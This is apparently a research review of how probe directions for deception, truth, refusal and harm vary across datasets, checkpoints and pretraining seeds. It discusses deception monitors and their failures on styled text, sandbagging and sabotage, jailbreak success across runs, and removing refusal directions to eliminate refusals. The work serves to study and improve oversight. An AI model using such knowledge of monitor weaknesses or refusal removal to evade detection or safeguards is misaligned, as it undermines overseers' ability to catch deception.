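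Two probes can be nearly orthogonal and still agree almost perfectly, even when both are trained with logistic regression. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on several kinds of truth in Llama-3.3-70B. A probe trained on definitions ("A triangle has three sides") reached an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical facts, yet its cosine with the probe trained on those facts was near zero. This happened because the activations had 8,192 coordinates but varied mainly along fewer than 200 effective dimensions. A probe's weights along the remaining dimensions barely affect its scores but count fully in the cosine.

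Ying and colleagues therefore weight the cosine between probes w_A and w_B by Σ, the covariance matrix of the test activations:

w_AᵀΣw_B / √(w_AᵀΣw_A · w_BᵀΣw_B)

The weighted cosine between two probes is the correlation between their scores on the test data. If activations have two uncorrelated coordinates with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, the probes (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a raw cosine of zero, but their scores correlate at 0.98. Across pairs of datasets, the weighted cosine accounted for 98% of the variance in transfer AUROC and the raw cosine for 56%.

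The weighted version computes Σ from activations, which differ between checkpoints. Researchers comparing two checkpoints need to state which checkpoint's activations they used, or report the results for both.

The penalty on large weights is another setting that can change a conclusion. Ying and colleagues found that sycophantic answers were further from other falsehoods in chat models than in base models. The difference appeared in their main analysis for the Llama models, but in two Qwen pairs only when they raised the penalty from 0.0001 to 1. A team that tested only Qwen with the weaker penalty might have concluded that post-training made no difference.

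### How much depends on the sample

Even with everything else fixed, a direction depends on which examples are in the dataset. The bootstrap is a common way to estimate this variation. It refits the direction many times on examples drawn at random, with replacement, from the original data. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) did this 200 times for probes that detect moral concepts such as harm. The mean cosine between the refitted directions and the original was 0.74 to 0.80 in layers 0 to 5 and above 0.80 in layers 6 to 15.

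Bootstrap cosines make a direction look more stable than it is, because each resample is drawn from the data that produced the original direction. Suppose sampling noise makes up a share r of the original direction's squared length, and resampling adds the same amount of noise again. In thousands of dimensions, these two noise terms are almost perpendicular to each other and to the true direction. The bootstrap cosine is then c = 1/√(1 + r), while directions from two independent samples of the same size would have a cosine of 1 − r, or 2 − 1/c². A bootstrap cosine of 0.80 therefore corresponds to 0.44 between independent samples, and one of 0.95 corresponds to 0.89. This calculation suits directions computed as a difference of means, but is only a rough guide for those from logistic regression.

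A more direct check is to split the examples in half, fit a direction on each half and take the cosine between the two directions. This cosine is called the split-half reliability. A researcher should expect the same cosine between two training runs with identical refusal directions if each run were measured on a different half.

AUROC is usually steadier than the direction, at least when the training and test data come from the same dataset. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested probes for whether a model's answer was correct, using three random seeds for the training and test splits. The standard deviation of AUROC was below 0.02 in 10 of 11 models. But when probes had to transfer to another dataset, the standard deviation was about 0.20 in Mistral-7B and Gemma-2B, so a transfer result from one seed could be badly misleading.

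Small datasets add to the problem. One informal replication on smaller models used 84 honest and 203 deceptive dialogues from the roleplaying set of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. Each test set had only about 17 honest dialogues, and the AUROC from a single training and test split ranged from 0.88 to 0.97 depending on the seed. The standard error of an AUROC is roughly 0.03 for a test set of that size, so chance alone could produce most of this range.

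### Several kinds of deception, or style and prompt format?

Probes that are nearly perfect on one dataset often fail on another, and sampling noise can't explain this. They may fail because models represent several kinds of deception differently, or because each probe learns the style or prompt format that happens to accompany deception in its training data.

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) tested four hypotheses in Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters:

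- Deception lies along a single direction.
- It occupies a subspace of several dimensions.
- It fills a cone, so that deceptive activations are positive combinations of several directions.
- The probes respond to entropy, the model's uncertainty about the next token, and not to deception as such.

The evidence against the entropy hypothesis is strong. The correlation between probe scores and entropy never exceeded 0.454, and removing the part of the signal that entropy could explain lowered AUROC by at most 0.004. Support for a subspace was mixed. No set of dimensions passed the significance test, but probes that used five or more dimensions recovered the signal.

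*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* also rejects a single deception direction, partly because probes limited to one dimension scored only 0.61 to 0.80. The paper chose these dimensions by principal component analysis, which finds the axes along which activations vary most. The axis of greatest variation may not be the one that separates honest from deceptive examples, and an ordinary linear probe, which also uses a single direction, scored at least 0.998 on the same data.

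The poor transfer between datasets is better evidence. In the 12- and 27-billion-parameter models, refitting the probe at the layer that worked best for the new dataset made transfer slightly worse, so a poor choice of layer was not the cause.

Other results from the study favour the style explanation. The models responded in eight styles, including pirate talk, Shakespearean English and sarcasm. On these responses, the mean AUROC of probes trained on neutral text fell to 0.759 in the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.485, about chance, in the largest. Adding four of the styles to the training data raised AUROC on the other four to 0.979 and 0.983. The largest model therefore had a usable signal, but training only on neutral text had led the probe to learn something else.

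In the main dataset, 29% to 41% of the responses labelled deceptive were correct answers that the model gave despite an instruction to lie. To reach 0.998 under those labels, a probe has to recognise the instruction to lie, whether or not the model obeys it.

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, looked for a better direction without adding training data. They trained probes on roleplaying in Llama-3.1-8B and tested them on three other datasets. Two were about insider trading: in one the model reported on its trade, and in the other it answered a direct question about it. The third was about sandbagging. The standard probe already did well on the direct questions (0.874), so there was little to improve. For the other two datasets, they kept the same training examples but restricted the probe to selected principal components.

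| Probe, always trained on roleplaying | AUROC, insider trading report | AUROC, sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| All dimensions | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| 19 components chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Components chosen with test labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |

In the last row, the team added components one at a time, each time choosing the one that most improved performance on labelled examples from the test dataset. This row is an upper bound, because an operator facing a new kind of deception wouldn't have those labels. For the middle row, the team gave a language model the highest- and lowest-scoring examples on each component and had it rate how well the contrast would generalise. Using these ratings closed 78% of the gap to the upper bound on the insider trading report and 25% on sandbagging.

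Choosing the components that the original probe weighted most heavily gave no improvement, as one would expect if that probe relied on surface features of the roleplaying data. The experiment used one model and one training set, and did not test whether the chosen components affect the model's behaviour.

In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026), Mahadik and Skapars also restricted the probe, but took the components from other data. They had Llama 3.2-3B answer questions as deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and honest ones, such as a fact-checker. They trained probes on only the three main axes of variation among these personas. Transfer improved for most pairs of datasets, though some probes did worse on the dataset they were trained on. This also fits the style explanation, since a probe that can no longer use its training dataset's quirks should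 do slightly worse on that dataset and better on others.

More complex detectors have the same problem. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to report whether they had lied. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie in the training data but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on new types. Training on denials of one ability helped detect feigned weakness at chess, while training on factual lies did not help with roleplay. Surface similarity predicted transfer better than the team's categories of lie did. The labels were also uncertain, since a second review changed about a quarter of them.

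Style doesn't explain every failure to transfer, however. To study sycophancy, Ying and colleagues paired examples that had the same question and user biography and differed only in which answer the user preferred and which the model gave, so neither style nor format could reveal the label. Probes trained on other kinds of truth still scored only about 0.55 on these examples. This is the best evidence for distinct kinds of deception, although moving from plain statements to long multiple-choice prompts may have contributed to the low score. But a single probe trained on all the datasets did well on every one, so the kinds share at least one usable direction, which training on only one kind may miss.

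Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained probes on much broader data, with 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. Their strongest probes reached an AUROC of 0.987 at detecting sabotage by coding agents. They also distinguished true from false denials of a hidden goal when the text had the same structure, which a probe that relied on style could not do. These probes are small neural networks that read many layers and tokens, so their success doesn't establish that one direction is enough. The team varied the number of examples but always used all 28 sources, so the gain from more data can't be credited to diversity alone.

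The studies suggest that style and prompt format cause much of the failure to transfer, because changing a probe's training data or the dimensions it can use often fixes the failure without changing the model. Sycophancy and probably sandbagging are different enough that a probe needs training examples of them.

### What to hold fixed between checkpoints

Suppose a team finds a cosine of 0.5 between the deception directions of two checkpoints. Luikham found about the same value within one checkpoint just by changing the dataset. To attribute the difference to training, the team has to use the same system prompts, chat template, examples and labelling rule at both checkpoints. It also has to use the same layer, token positions, standardisation, fitting method and penalty. If the best layer changes during training, reporting every layer is safer than choosing the best one separately for each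 checkpoint, which would mix a change of layer with a change of direction.

The responses are harder to hold fixed. If each checkpoint writes its own, the text changes along with the model. If both process the same text, the later checkpoint may be given words it would not have written, and labels based on what the earlier checkpoint treated as true may no longer apply. Hollinsworth and colleagues avoid the labelling problem in most of their training data by labelling a statement false when it contradicts something earlier in the transcript, so the label doesn't depend on the model. Fixed text with these labels suits a comparison of directions, but responses from each checkpoint better test whether a monitor would detect that checkpoint's own deception.

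The team also needs to measure how much the direction varies within each checkpoint. It can split the examples into halves, fit a direction on each half, and compare the two directions, first within each checkpoint and then between checkpoints. The comparison between checkpoints needs to use different halves because directions fitted on the same examples share some of their sampling errors, which can make two models look more alike than they are. If the cosine is 0.85 within each checkpoint and 0.80 between them, training has moved the direction very little, even though a cosine of 0.80 corresponds to an angle of 37 degrees.

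## Training the same model again with a different seed

Two models pretrained on the same data with the same code, but with different random seeds, can reach nearly the same average accuracy. If a probe direction depended only on the data and the training method, it would appear in both models. For refusal, the main evidence comes from Chang and colleagues' 150 one-billion-parameter models. They first compared which jailbreaks worked on each model, then compared refusal directions, in most detail for twelve models trained on one dataset.

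### Which jailbreaks work depends on the pretraining run

The base models were each trained on 100 billion tokens and come from DataDecide, a public collection for studying how pretraining data affects models. The team fine-tuned every base model on Tülu 3, an open collection of example replies that includes refusals, and then applied preference optimisation. They gave each finished model 3,212 prompts that wrap a harmful request in a jailbreak, sampled 20 replies per prompt, and used a classifier to label each reply as a refusal or not. This gave each model a non-refusal rate for each prompt. The correlation between two models' rates measures the extent to which the same prompts get past both.

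Twenty replies give only a rough estimate of each rate, so even two identical models would correlate at less than 1. To correct for this, the team first estimated the reliability of each model's rates by comparing its odd- and even-numbered replies. They then divided the observed correlation between two models by the geometric mean of their reliabilities. For one typical pair of models from different pretraining runs, the correction raised the correlation from 0.771 to 0.813.

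| What the two models share | Mean corrected correlation |
|---|---|
| The same base model, with safety examples in a different order | 0.984 |
| The same dataset and pretraining seed, but separate runs (one dataset only) | 0.844 |
| The same dataset, with different pretraining seeds | 0.811 |
| Neither the dataset nor the pretraining run | 0.779 |

Changing the post-training seed had almost no effect on the correlation. A new pretraining seed lowered it by 0.173, and changing the dataset as well lowered it by only another 0.032. The three changes ranked in the same order in all 25 datasets. The gap between models that shared a base model and models that shared only a dataset also appeared at 150 and 300 million parameters. It barely changed with different safety examples.

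The classifier missed many refusals. It put the average non-refusal rate at 53%, which an audit lowered to 28%. Two of the researchers therefore labelled 1,200 replies from four models by hand, without knowing which model had written each one. Their labels gave a gap of 0.156 (95% interval 0.036 to 0.294), compared with 0.203 from the classifier on the same replies, so the classifier didn't create the effect, though it may exaggerate it.

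A correlation of 0.811 makes separate runs look more alike than they are, because nearly every model refuses the bluntest requests and complies with the strongest jailbreaks. Some of the prompts combined 300 harmful requests with 91 attack templates, so the team could estimate and subtract the average effect of each request and each template. The correlation between separate runs then fell to about 0.42, and the gap grew from 0.210 to 0.525. The most effective template was the same for two fine-tuned copies of one base model in 67% of pairs, but for models from different pretraining seeds in only 27%. The rates were distinctive enough to match all 75 base models to their second fine-tuned copies.

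The dataset accounted for 49% of the variation in average non-refusal, compared with 32% for the base model and 19% for the post-training seed, although the intervals around these shares are wide.

### Repeating a run from the same seed

Two pretraining runs with the same seed can still differ, because graphics processors add numbers in varying orders. This changes the rounding, and small differences can grow over a long run. To measure this effect, Chang and colleagues pretrained one base model twice more from its original seed and the same starting weights.

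The 0.844 in the table is the average over the three resulting pairs of runs. On the same dataset, models with different seeds correlated at 0.814 and models with a shared base at 0.985, so repeating the seed closed less than a fifth of the gap. Hardware and software explain little of the difference, because the two reruns used the same machines and still correlated at only 0.851. The team also trained runs that shared only the initial weights or only the data order with another run. Both kinds of pair correlated at 0.822, and pairs that shared neither correlated at 0.823.

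*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports a similar result for subliminal learning, in which one model picks up a trait from another by training on outputs unrelated to the trait. The study retrained Pythia-160M, a small public model, with the same initial weights and data order as the original. Traits passed between the original and the retrained model only about as well as between models with the same initial weights but different data orders.

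*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) combined the initial weights and data orders of ten seeds in small six-layer models. Neither the initial weights nor the data order alone predicted how well a combination would generalise after fine-tuning, and the best combination outperformed both of the original runs it drew from. However, a linear probe fitted to the base models before fine-tuning did predict later generalisation across seeds, so the differences that matter for fine-tuning were already present in the base models' activations.

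A developer therefore can't recover an old base model by running its seed again, and should treat the result as a new model when deciding whether to refit a probe. Two runs that start from the same weights might still have partly aligned axes. Chang and colleagues report cosines only for runs with different seeds, so their results don't show whether this happens.

### How reliably researchers can measure a refusal direction

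Reblitz-Richardson measured the split-half reliability of refusal directions in OLMo-3 with 200 random splits of 400 requests that the model refused and 400 that it complied with. A direction computed from half the prompts is noisier than one computed from all of them, so he corrected the half-sample value r with the Spearman–Brown formula, 2r/(1 + r). The corrected reliability was 0.99 in both the base model and the chat model. This is far higher than one would guess from the deception directions that Luikham compared, although those came from different datasets.

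Chang and colleagues also split their prompts in half, but they compared scores instead of directions. In each of the twelve models, they fitted one direction on each half and correlated the two directions' scores on the jailbreak prompts. After the same Spearman–Brown step, the correlations were between 0.993 and 0.999. The scores are therefore reliable, but the directions may not be, since two directions that differ only where activations barely vary give nearly the same scores.

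Refusal directions in two fine-tuned copies of one base model were about 19 degrees apart, a cosine of 0.947. If those directions are as reliable as the ones in OLMo-3, correcting for sampling error means dividing the cosine by 0.99, which gives 0.957, or about 17 degrees. Most of the angle would then be a real difference between the copies.

### Where the direction sits and how it is oriented

The twelve models are four fine-tuned copies of each of three base models. For each model, Chang and colleagues computed the difference between mean activations on 256 harmful and 256 harmless instructions, at 16 layers and seven template tokens. They then applied the filters of Arditi and colleagues, which keep a candidate direction only if it controls refusal and doesn't change the model's other behaviour too much.

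None of the 112 candidates passed in all twelve models. The most successful one, at layer 11 and the second-to-last template token, passed in five. The same place was also the most successful across 72 models trained on the other 24 datasets, but it passed in only 14 of them. When the team instead picked the best place for each model, five models had no candidate that passed, and the team had to drop the limit on side effects. Four of these five shared a base model. The chosen places ranged from layer 9 to layer 11 and from the start of the template to its end.

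Comparing runs at one fixed place therefore measures some models where their refusal direction works poorly, while using each model's best place compares different positions. The raw cosines are near zero either way. At the fixed place, directions from different pretraining seeds had a mean cosine of −0.021, and no pair exceeded 0.046 in absolute value. At each model's best place, the reported cosines ranged from −0.019 to 0.032.

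These models have 2,048 dimensions, in which about 95% of random pairs of directions have cosines between −0.043 and 0.043, so the values look like chance. The slightly negative mean is not evidence that the directions are opposed. The 48 pairs of models come from only three pairs of base models, and copies of one base model have nearly the same direction. The 48 pairs are therefore closer to three independent measurements, which would give a standard error of about 0.013.

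### Carrying a direction from one run to another

Near-zero cosines don't show that the runs represent refusal differently, because rotating a model's axes doesn't change its outputs. Chang and colleagues therefore fitted a Procrustes rotation between pairs of models and used it to map one run's refusal direction into the other. They removed the mapped direction from the second model's activations and measured how much less often the model refused plainly harmful requests. They then divided this drop by the drop from removing the model's own direction. A value of 1 means that removing the mapped direction reduced refusals as much as removing the model's own.

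| Direction removed | Mean relative effect | Range over 12 models |
|---|---|---|
| From another copy of the same base model, not rotated | 1.007 | 0.810 to 1.264 |
| From another pretraining run, not rotated | 0.003 | −0.018 to 0.025 |
| From another pretraining run, rotated | 0.903 | 0.427 to 1.200 |
| From another pretraining run, with a rotation fitted on mismatched prompts | 0.043 | −0.117 to 0.289 |

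The team decided in advance to count a transfer as successful if its relative effect was at least 0.5 and exceeded that of the mismatched rotation by at least 0.3. Eleven of the twelve models met this criterion, and the other had a relative effect of 0.427. When the team standardised each coordinate before fitting, that model's relative effect rose to 1.050, but a different model failed. Each base model received directions from only one other base model, so the twelve results come from three pairs of pretraining runs, each tested four times.

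The simplest reading is that separate runs learn the same refusal direction in rotated coordinates, but two other results complicate it. First, without the chat-template tokens, the rotation aligned the two directions poorly in copies of one base model. The rotation may therefore match only how the two models handle a few fixed tokens, which is a weaker finding than a match in how they handle language in general.

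Better alignment also didn't bring larger effects. In three copies of another base model, carried directions with a cosine of only about 0.5 to any of the model's own candidates had relative effects of 0.90 to 1.20. A ceiling effect could explain this, since removing a model's own direction eliminated most refusals and removing a half-aligned direction might do the same. But in three other models, directions with cosines above 0.9 had relative effects of only 0.59 to 0.79, which a ceiling effect can't explain. The team concluded that a rotation can carry a working direction between runs, but not that this direction is the same as the receiving model's own.

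The mismatched rotation is also a limited control if it paired harmful prompts with harmless ones, because that scrambles the labels too. Bosco and Srinivasan, whose method the team followed, also tested whether removing any direction would have the same effect. They sent a random direction through the correct map and took out any component along the recipient's refusal direction. Removing the result from the recipient did much less than removing the mapped refusal direction, so the effect depends on which direction is removed.

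### A harm direction that mostly recorded how prompts ended

To check whether two runs rank the same prompts as most likely to draw a refusal, which cosines don't measure, researchers can score a shared set of prompts with each model's own direction and correlate the scores. This method doesn't require aligning the models' activation spaces, but Chang and colleagues also showed that it can be badly misleading.

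They fitted a harm direction at the last token of each instruction, where Zhao and colleagues had found harmfulness most clearly represented. Scores along this direction, at layer 13, correlated at 0.989 to 0.994 between pretraining seeds in 21 of the 25 datasets. The correlations were this high because the direction separated harmful from harmless instructions by how they ended, and did so consistently across runs. In 71 of the 75 runs, the identity of the last token explained 97% to 99% of the variation in scores. Of the harmful instructions used to fit the direction, 84% ended in a word, compared with 19% of the harmless ones, most of which presumably ended in punctuation.

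When the team subtracted the average score for each last token, the correlation between seeds dropped to 0.74, about the same as for refusal scores. In the four other runs, each from a different dataset, the last token explained only 3% to 5% of the variation, and the scores correlated with those of other runs at 0.13 to 0.18. The team couldn't determine what the harm direction measured in those runs and stopped using it as a comparison.

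These results don't refute Zhao and colleagues, who had causal evidence that their harmfulness direction affected a model's judgement of harm. But they mean that how informative agreement between runs is depends on the prompts used to measure it. If the harmful and harmless prompts differ in some trivial way, every run can learn that difference, and the resulting probes will agree almost perfectly while detecting it instead of harmfulness.

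### One score per prompt and half of the behavioural gap

Refusal scores were more consistent. At layer 11, they correlated at 0.93 to 0.98 between two copies of one base model, and at 0.42 to 0.67 between models from different pretraining seeds. The lower correlations could reflect a harmless difference in measurement or the disagreement also seen in the models' behaviour.

Chang and colleagues took pairs of models trained with different seeds and checked whether the model with the higher refusal score on a prompt also refused it more often. At layer 11, the correlation between the difference in scores and the difference in refusals was a modest 0.306, over 72 pairs from 24 new datasets. At layer 13 and the last template token, it was 0.575. The team had found this layer and token by searching the original twelve models, but they registered the choice before looking at the new datasets,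 so the search didn't inflate the second result. The correlation was 0.580 after they removed the effect of last tokens, so last tokens didn't explain it. They also tested whether the score was just an early reading of a decision the model had already reached. Controlling for the refusal decision obtained by applying the model's output layer to the same activation lowered the correlation only to 0.528.

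A correlation does not show whether the scores influence behaviour, so the team gave one run the scores from another. For each prompt, they measured model O's score in standard deviations from O's average, then shifted model M's activations along M's own refusal direction until M had the same standardised score. The experiment needed no rotation because it did not apply O's direction to M. M's average score stayed the same, so M refused about as often as before, but on different prompts.

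The measure of success was the closure. Write r(M, O) for the correlation between the two models' non-refusal rates, M′ for the altered model and T for another copy of M's base model. Then

closure = (r(M′, O) − r(M, O)) / (r(M, T) − r(M, O)).

Closure is 0 if M became no more similar to O, and 1 if it became as similar to O as two copies of one base model are to each other. In the first three pairs, the correlation rose from 0.80–0.84 to 0.89–0.90, while copies of one base model correlated at about 0.98. With round numbers from those ranges, a rise from 0.82 to 0.90 with a target of 0.984 gives a closure of 0.49.

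Mean closure over twelve combinations of M and O was 0.492, ranging from 0.395 to 0.622. Assigning O's scores to the wrong prompts gave a closure of −1.229, meaning that M became less like O. Scores from another copy of O's base model worked as well as O's own (0.498), so the effect depends on the pretraining run and not on the particular fine-tuned copy. The same operation at layer 11 had almost no effect (0.029). All twelve combinations came from the three base models of a single dataset, so the mean closure may differ for other models or datasets.

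About half of the difference between runs in which jailbreaks worked therefore depended on one number per prompt, its position along the refusal direction. The direction has a similar role in each run, but individual prompts fall at different points along it. A refusal probe refitted after a new pretraining run will probably work on average, but it may miss jailbreaks that the old probe caught. An operator would have to test it on individual attacks as well as measure its overall AUROC.

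### Steering vectors across nine Pythia seeds

McCann studied nine public seeds of Pythia-70m, a base model with 70 million parameters and no safety training. One experiment used sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite each activation as a sum of a few learned features. The encoder, which measures how strongly each feature is present, works much like a large set of linear probes. When McCann applied one seed's autoencoder to another seed's activations, it reconstructed most layers worse than a constant guess would. After a Procrustes rotation aligned the two seeds' activations, the autoencoder recovered 85% to 99% of the variance.

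Individual features matched less well. McCann correlated how strongly each feature responded to the same text in two seeds. The average correlation was below 0.08 at every layer without the rotation and between 0.25 and 0.44 with it. As with refusal in the larger models, a rotation recovered most of the overall arrangement, but responses to individual inputs still differed considerably between seeds.

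One of the paper's results doesn't fit its own account. Without any rotation, features from different seeds' autoencoders had matching directions, with an average best cosine of 0.91 to 0.93. If the axes were randomly rotated, the best match among about 4,000 unrelated features in 512 dimensions would be around 0.16. McCann interprets the high cosines as real agreement that hides a failure elsewhere in the autoencoder. The autoencoders may instead have all started training from the same random weights, with many features barely moving, in which case the cosines would be weak evidence about the models.

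McCann also computed difference-of-means vectors for sentiment, names and the size of numbers in a model trained with one seed, and added them unchanged to the activations of models trained with other seeds. He calls the result inverted transfer. This seems to conflict with Chang and colleagues, who found that unrotated refusal directions had almost no effect and remark that they did not see the inversion.

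Much of the conflict comes from the word "inverted". McCann calls a vector "inverted" when it changes another seed's output more than the output of the seed it came from. The vectors changed other seeds' outputs 1.8 to 10 times as much, measured by KL divergence. KL divergence measures the size of a change but not its direction, so the experiment doesn't show that a vector for positive sentiment made another seed more negative. The vectors may simply have disrupted the other models.

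The two teams also intervened differently: one added a vector, and the other removed a direction. Adding a vector moves an activation by the vector's full length. In an unrelated model, this can push the activation outside its normal range, and the output may change a great deal. Removing a direction subtracts only the part of the activation that lies along it. For a random direction in 2,048 dimensions, that part is typically about 2% of the activation's length, so removing it has almost no effect. Chang and colleagues also counted only refusals, while McCann's measure includes any change in the output. A direction with no particular meaning in the second model could therefore produce both results.

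McCann recommends rotating steering vectors before using them in another model, but the Pythia experiments show only that unrotated vectors fail. Chang and colleagues' rotated refusal directions test that advice more directly, in models about 14 times larger. In McCann's smallest experiment, five tiny transformers with the same frozen input and output weights learned to track nested brackets. A vector for nesting depth, which the shared output weights read directly, worked in the other models without rotation. This supports the account that vectors need rotating because the axes differ between models, since the shared weights apparently hold the axes in place.

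### Truth and deception directions

No published study appears to have compared truth or deception directions across pretraining seeds. Papers on truth probes report results for several seeds, but these may not be pretraining seeds. In *The Confidence Manifold*, for example, they control how the data are split and which answers the models sample.

The main obstacle is a lack of suitable models. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) acknowledges that most models come without alternative seeds and suggests Pythia and OLMo 2 as options. *PolyPythias* (2025) extended the Pythia collection to ten seeds at each of five sizes, but the largest has 410 million parameters and none has safety training. Marks and Tegmark found a clear linear separation of true and false statements in much larger models, so a negative result in Pythia might only reflect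 its size. The fine-tuned models that Chang and colleagues released, with up to one billion parameters, would allow a somewhat better test of truth probes but may still be too small for strategic deception. Larger sets take a lot of compute to train. Chang and colleagues cite one set of ten seven-billion-parameter runs that each took about 15,000 GPU-hours.

The closest evidence on truth compares different model families. *The Truth Stays in the Family* (2026) fitted truthfulness probes to the attention heads of Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B. The correlation between the two models rose from 0.10 to 0.31 after a Procrustes alignment, which the paper interprets as a sign of partly shared structure. However, it fitted the alignment on the same probe weights that it then aligned, which raises agreement even between unrelated models. With random weights of the same dimensions (1,024 heads and 128 weights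 per probe), the alignment would raise the correlation from zero to about 0.30. The increase is therefore weak evidence of shared structure unless it also appears on heads left out of the fit.

For deception, *Rift* (2026) reports that a probe trained on one model family detected lies in another, even when the prompts elicited the lies differently. The results across families were mixed when the study controlled for response length, so some of the transfer may come from length differences between lies and honest answers.

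The argument about rotations applies to any direction, so truth and deception directions from separate runs should also have raw cosines near zero. It is harder to predict whether refitted probes would agree on individual statements. Chang and colleagues' models all learned to refuse from the same safety examples, but their refusal scores still differed between runs. Developers rarely train models on a shared set of lies, so deception scores may differ more between runs.

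## Following directions through pretraining and post-training checkpoints

Directions from separate pretraining runs are nearly perpendicular, but a later checkpoint of the same run keeps the axes of the checkpoint it was trained from, so the raw cosine between their directions is meaningful. Researchers have used it to find out when a direction forms and which stages of training change it.

Most of this work uses the OLMo models, because Ai2 releases checkpoints from every stage. OLMo-3 has three stages of pretraining: a long first stage, a shorter one called mid-training, and a last one on long contexts. The resulting base model then goes through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), direct preference optimisation (DPO), and finally reinforcement learning. The final model is either a chat model, Instruct, or a reasoning model, Think.

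A checkpoint series shows when a direction changes but not why. The data, the objective and the course of optimisation all change between stages, as Labunets (2026) points out for OLMo-2 in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*. If a direction rotates during SFT, the cause could be the refusals in the data, the chat template or just a higher learning rate. Each series also follows a single run, and the direction might change differently in another run.

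### Moral content and harm during pretraining

Reblitz-Richardson tracked moral content in OLMo-3-7B across 25 checkpoints. He computed a difference-of-means direction between moral and neutral texts for each of three datasets, and treated the three-dimensional space they span as the model's moral subspace. The cosine similarity between this subspace and the one at the end of pretraining was 0.869 at step 1,000 and rose to 0.999. A probe for moral content classified perfectly at every checkpoint.

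That perfect score probably reflects vocabulary, since step 1,000 is only about 0.1% of the way through a first stage of more than 900,000 steps. Maruyama and Pace demonstrated the problem in *Harmfulness Directions in OLMo*, which covers 39 checkpoints of the same model, starting from its random initial weights. They computed difference-of-means directions at layer 15 for seven kinds of harmful prompt, including violence, hate speech and privacy violations, each against ordinary instructions. AUROC was very high even near initialisation, when the model had learned almost nothing. A random network still gives each token its own vector, which is enough to separate two sets of prompts that use different words.

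They then tried harder tests. When a language model rewrote the test prompts in different vocabulary, AUROC at early checkpoints fell from about 0.9 to between 0.6 and 0.8 for some kinds of harm. For violence and privacy it stayed near its maximum even at initialisation, so some cue had survived the rewriting. The best test paired each harmful prompt with a harmless version that had the same structure. AUROC on these pairs was near chance for the untrained model and rose fairly steadily during training. Paraphrasing the harmless versions made their structure differ again and brought back the high early scores.

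The cosines between checkpoints fell into three blocks: early and middle pretraining, late pretraining up to the base model, and everything after SFT. Directions within a block are similar, and similarity drops sharply between blocks. The boundaries within pretraining fall between evenly spaced checkpoints, so gaps in the sampling don't explain them. The largest change came between the base model and SFT. Maruyama and Pace don't know how many training steps separate those two checkpoints, so they can't rule out that the change is large only because there were many steps between them.

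All seven directions changed at the same points in training, and the average activation for harmless prompts moved at the same time. The simplest explanation is that activation space as a whole shifted, not that there was a change in what the model treats as harmful. Maruyama and Pace leave open whether a single map between checkpoints would account for most of the change. Procrustes alignment could settle this. If the cosine similarities between directions on either side of a block boundary rose to nearly 1 after alignment, the change at that boundary would be a change of axes.

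They also added the directions to the Instruct model's activations. Directions from the earliest checkpoints made its output incoherent or had no reliable effect. From about step 100,000, the directions changed its refusal rate modestly and predictably, and directions from any post-trained checkpoint had much stronger effects. From around step 80,000, harm directions also began to work as frozen probes on later checkpoints. A direction can therefore separate prompts long before adding it reliably changes the model's behavior.

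### Truth becomes easier to read

*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) studied truth probes using a dataset that leaves much less room for shortcuts. Each true statement, such as "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army", has a false twin that differs only in the answer ("United States Marine Corps"). The wrong answers are right answers for someone else, so the presence of particular words helps very little in telling true statements from false ones. Wu and Wei refitted a logistic-regression probe at each OLMo-3 checkpoint with a million labels and measured its error, defined as 1 − AUROC.

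| Checkpoint | Probe error, 7B | Probe error, 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the first stage (step 10,000 for 7B, 15,000 for 32B) | 0.286 | 0.177 |
| End of the first stage | 0.151 | 0.103 |
| End of mid-training | 0.105 | not measured |
| Released base model | 0.111 | 0.072 |
| Post-trained models | 0.096 | 0.062 |

This probe kept improving long after step 10,000, unlike the moral probe. Mid-training lowered the 7B model's error by almost a third, though it was much shorter than the first stage. Post-training lowered the error a little further, and all of that gain was present after SFT, with the SFT, DPO and final models within 0.002 of each other. Post-training helped more with 1,000 labels, a more realistic number for most safety teams, reducing the 7B model's error from 0.21 to between 0.14 and 0.16.

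These are refitted probes, so the errors don't show whether the direction stayed the same. They are most useful for planning. Across 20 base models from five families and six safety tasks, Wu and Wei found that with enough labels the error falls as a power of model size, E(N) = A·N^(−α), where N is the number of parameters in billions. With D labels, the error of their larger probe, which reads every layer and token, is approximately

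E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) · B / (B + D√N).

Before training, a probe starts at 0.5, which is chance, and it is halfway from there to its floor when D = B/√N. The constants A, α and B must be fitted for each family and task. When Wu and Wei fitted the laws to a family's smaller models, they predicted the next larger model's floor to within 0.02 in 72% of cases.

The laws fitted on base models must be refitted for chat models. The law for the single-layer probe has one more constant but the same halfway point. For this probe, Wu and Wei estimated B at 281 for Qwen2.5 base models and 16 for the Instruct versions. For the 7B model, the halfway point therefore falls from about 100 labels to about 6, which is fewer than the 32 labels in their smallest training set. The laws fitted on base models overestimated the Instruct models' error in all 56 comparisons, by 0.084 on average. A team that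 uses measurements on base models to plan a probe for a chat model will probably collect more labels than it needs.

### One large turn during supervised fine-tuning

In OLMo-3-7B, most of the change in the moral subspace after pretraining happened during SFT, which lowered the subspace's cosine with its base-model version to 0.757, an angle of about 41 degrees. DPO left the cosine at 0.757, and reinforcement learning kept it between 0.757 and 0.759.

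Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found the same pattern for a direction that separates tests from ordinary use. They computed the direction as the difference in mean activations at the last token, using 16 pairs of prompts from Hua and colleagues (2025), with a real user announced in one prompt of each pair and an AI evaluator in the other. The direction already partly separated benchmark questions from real user chats in the base models, and did so better after SFT.

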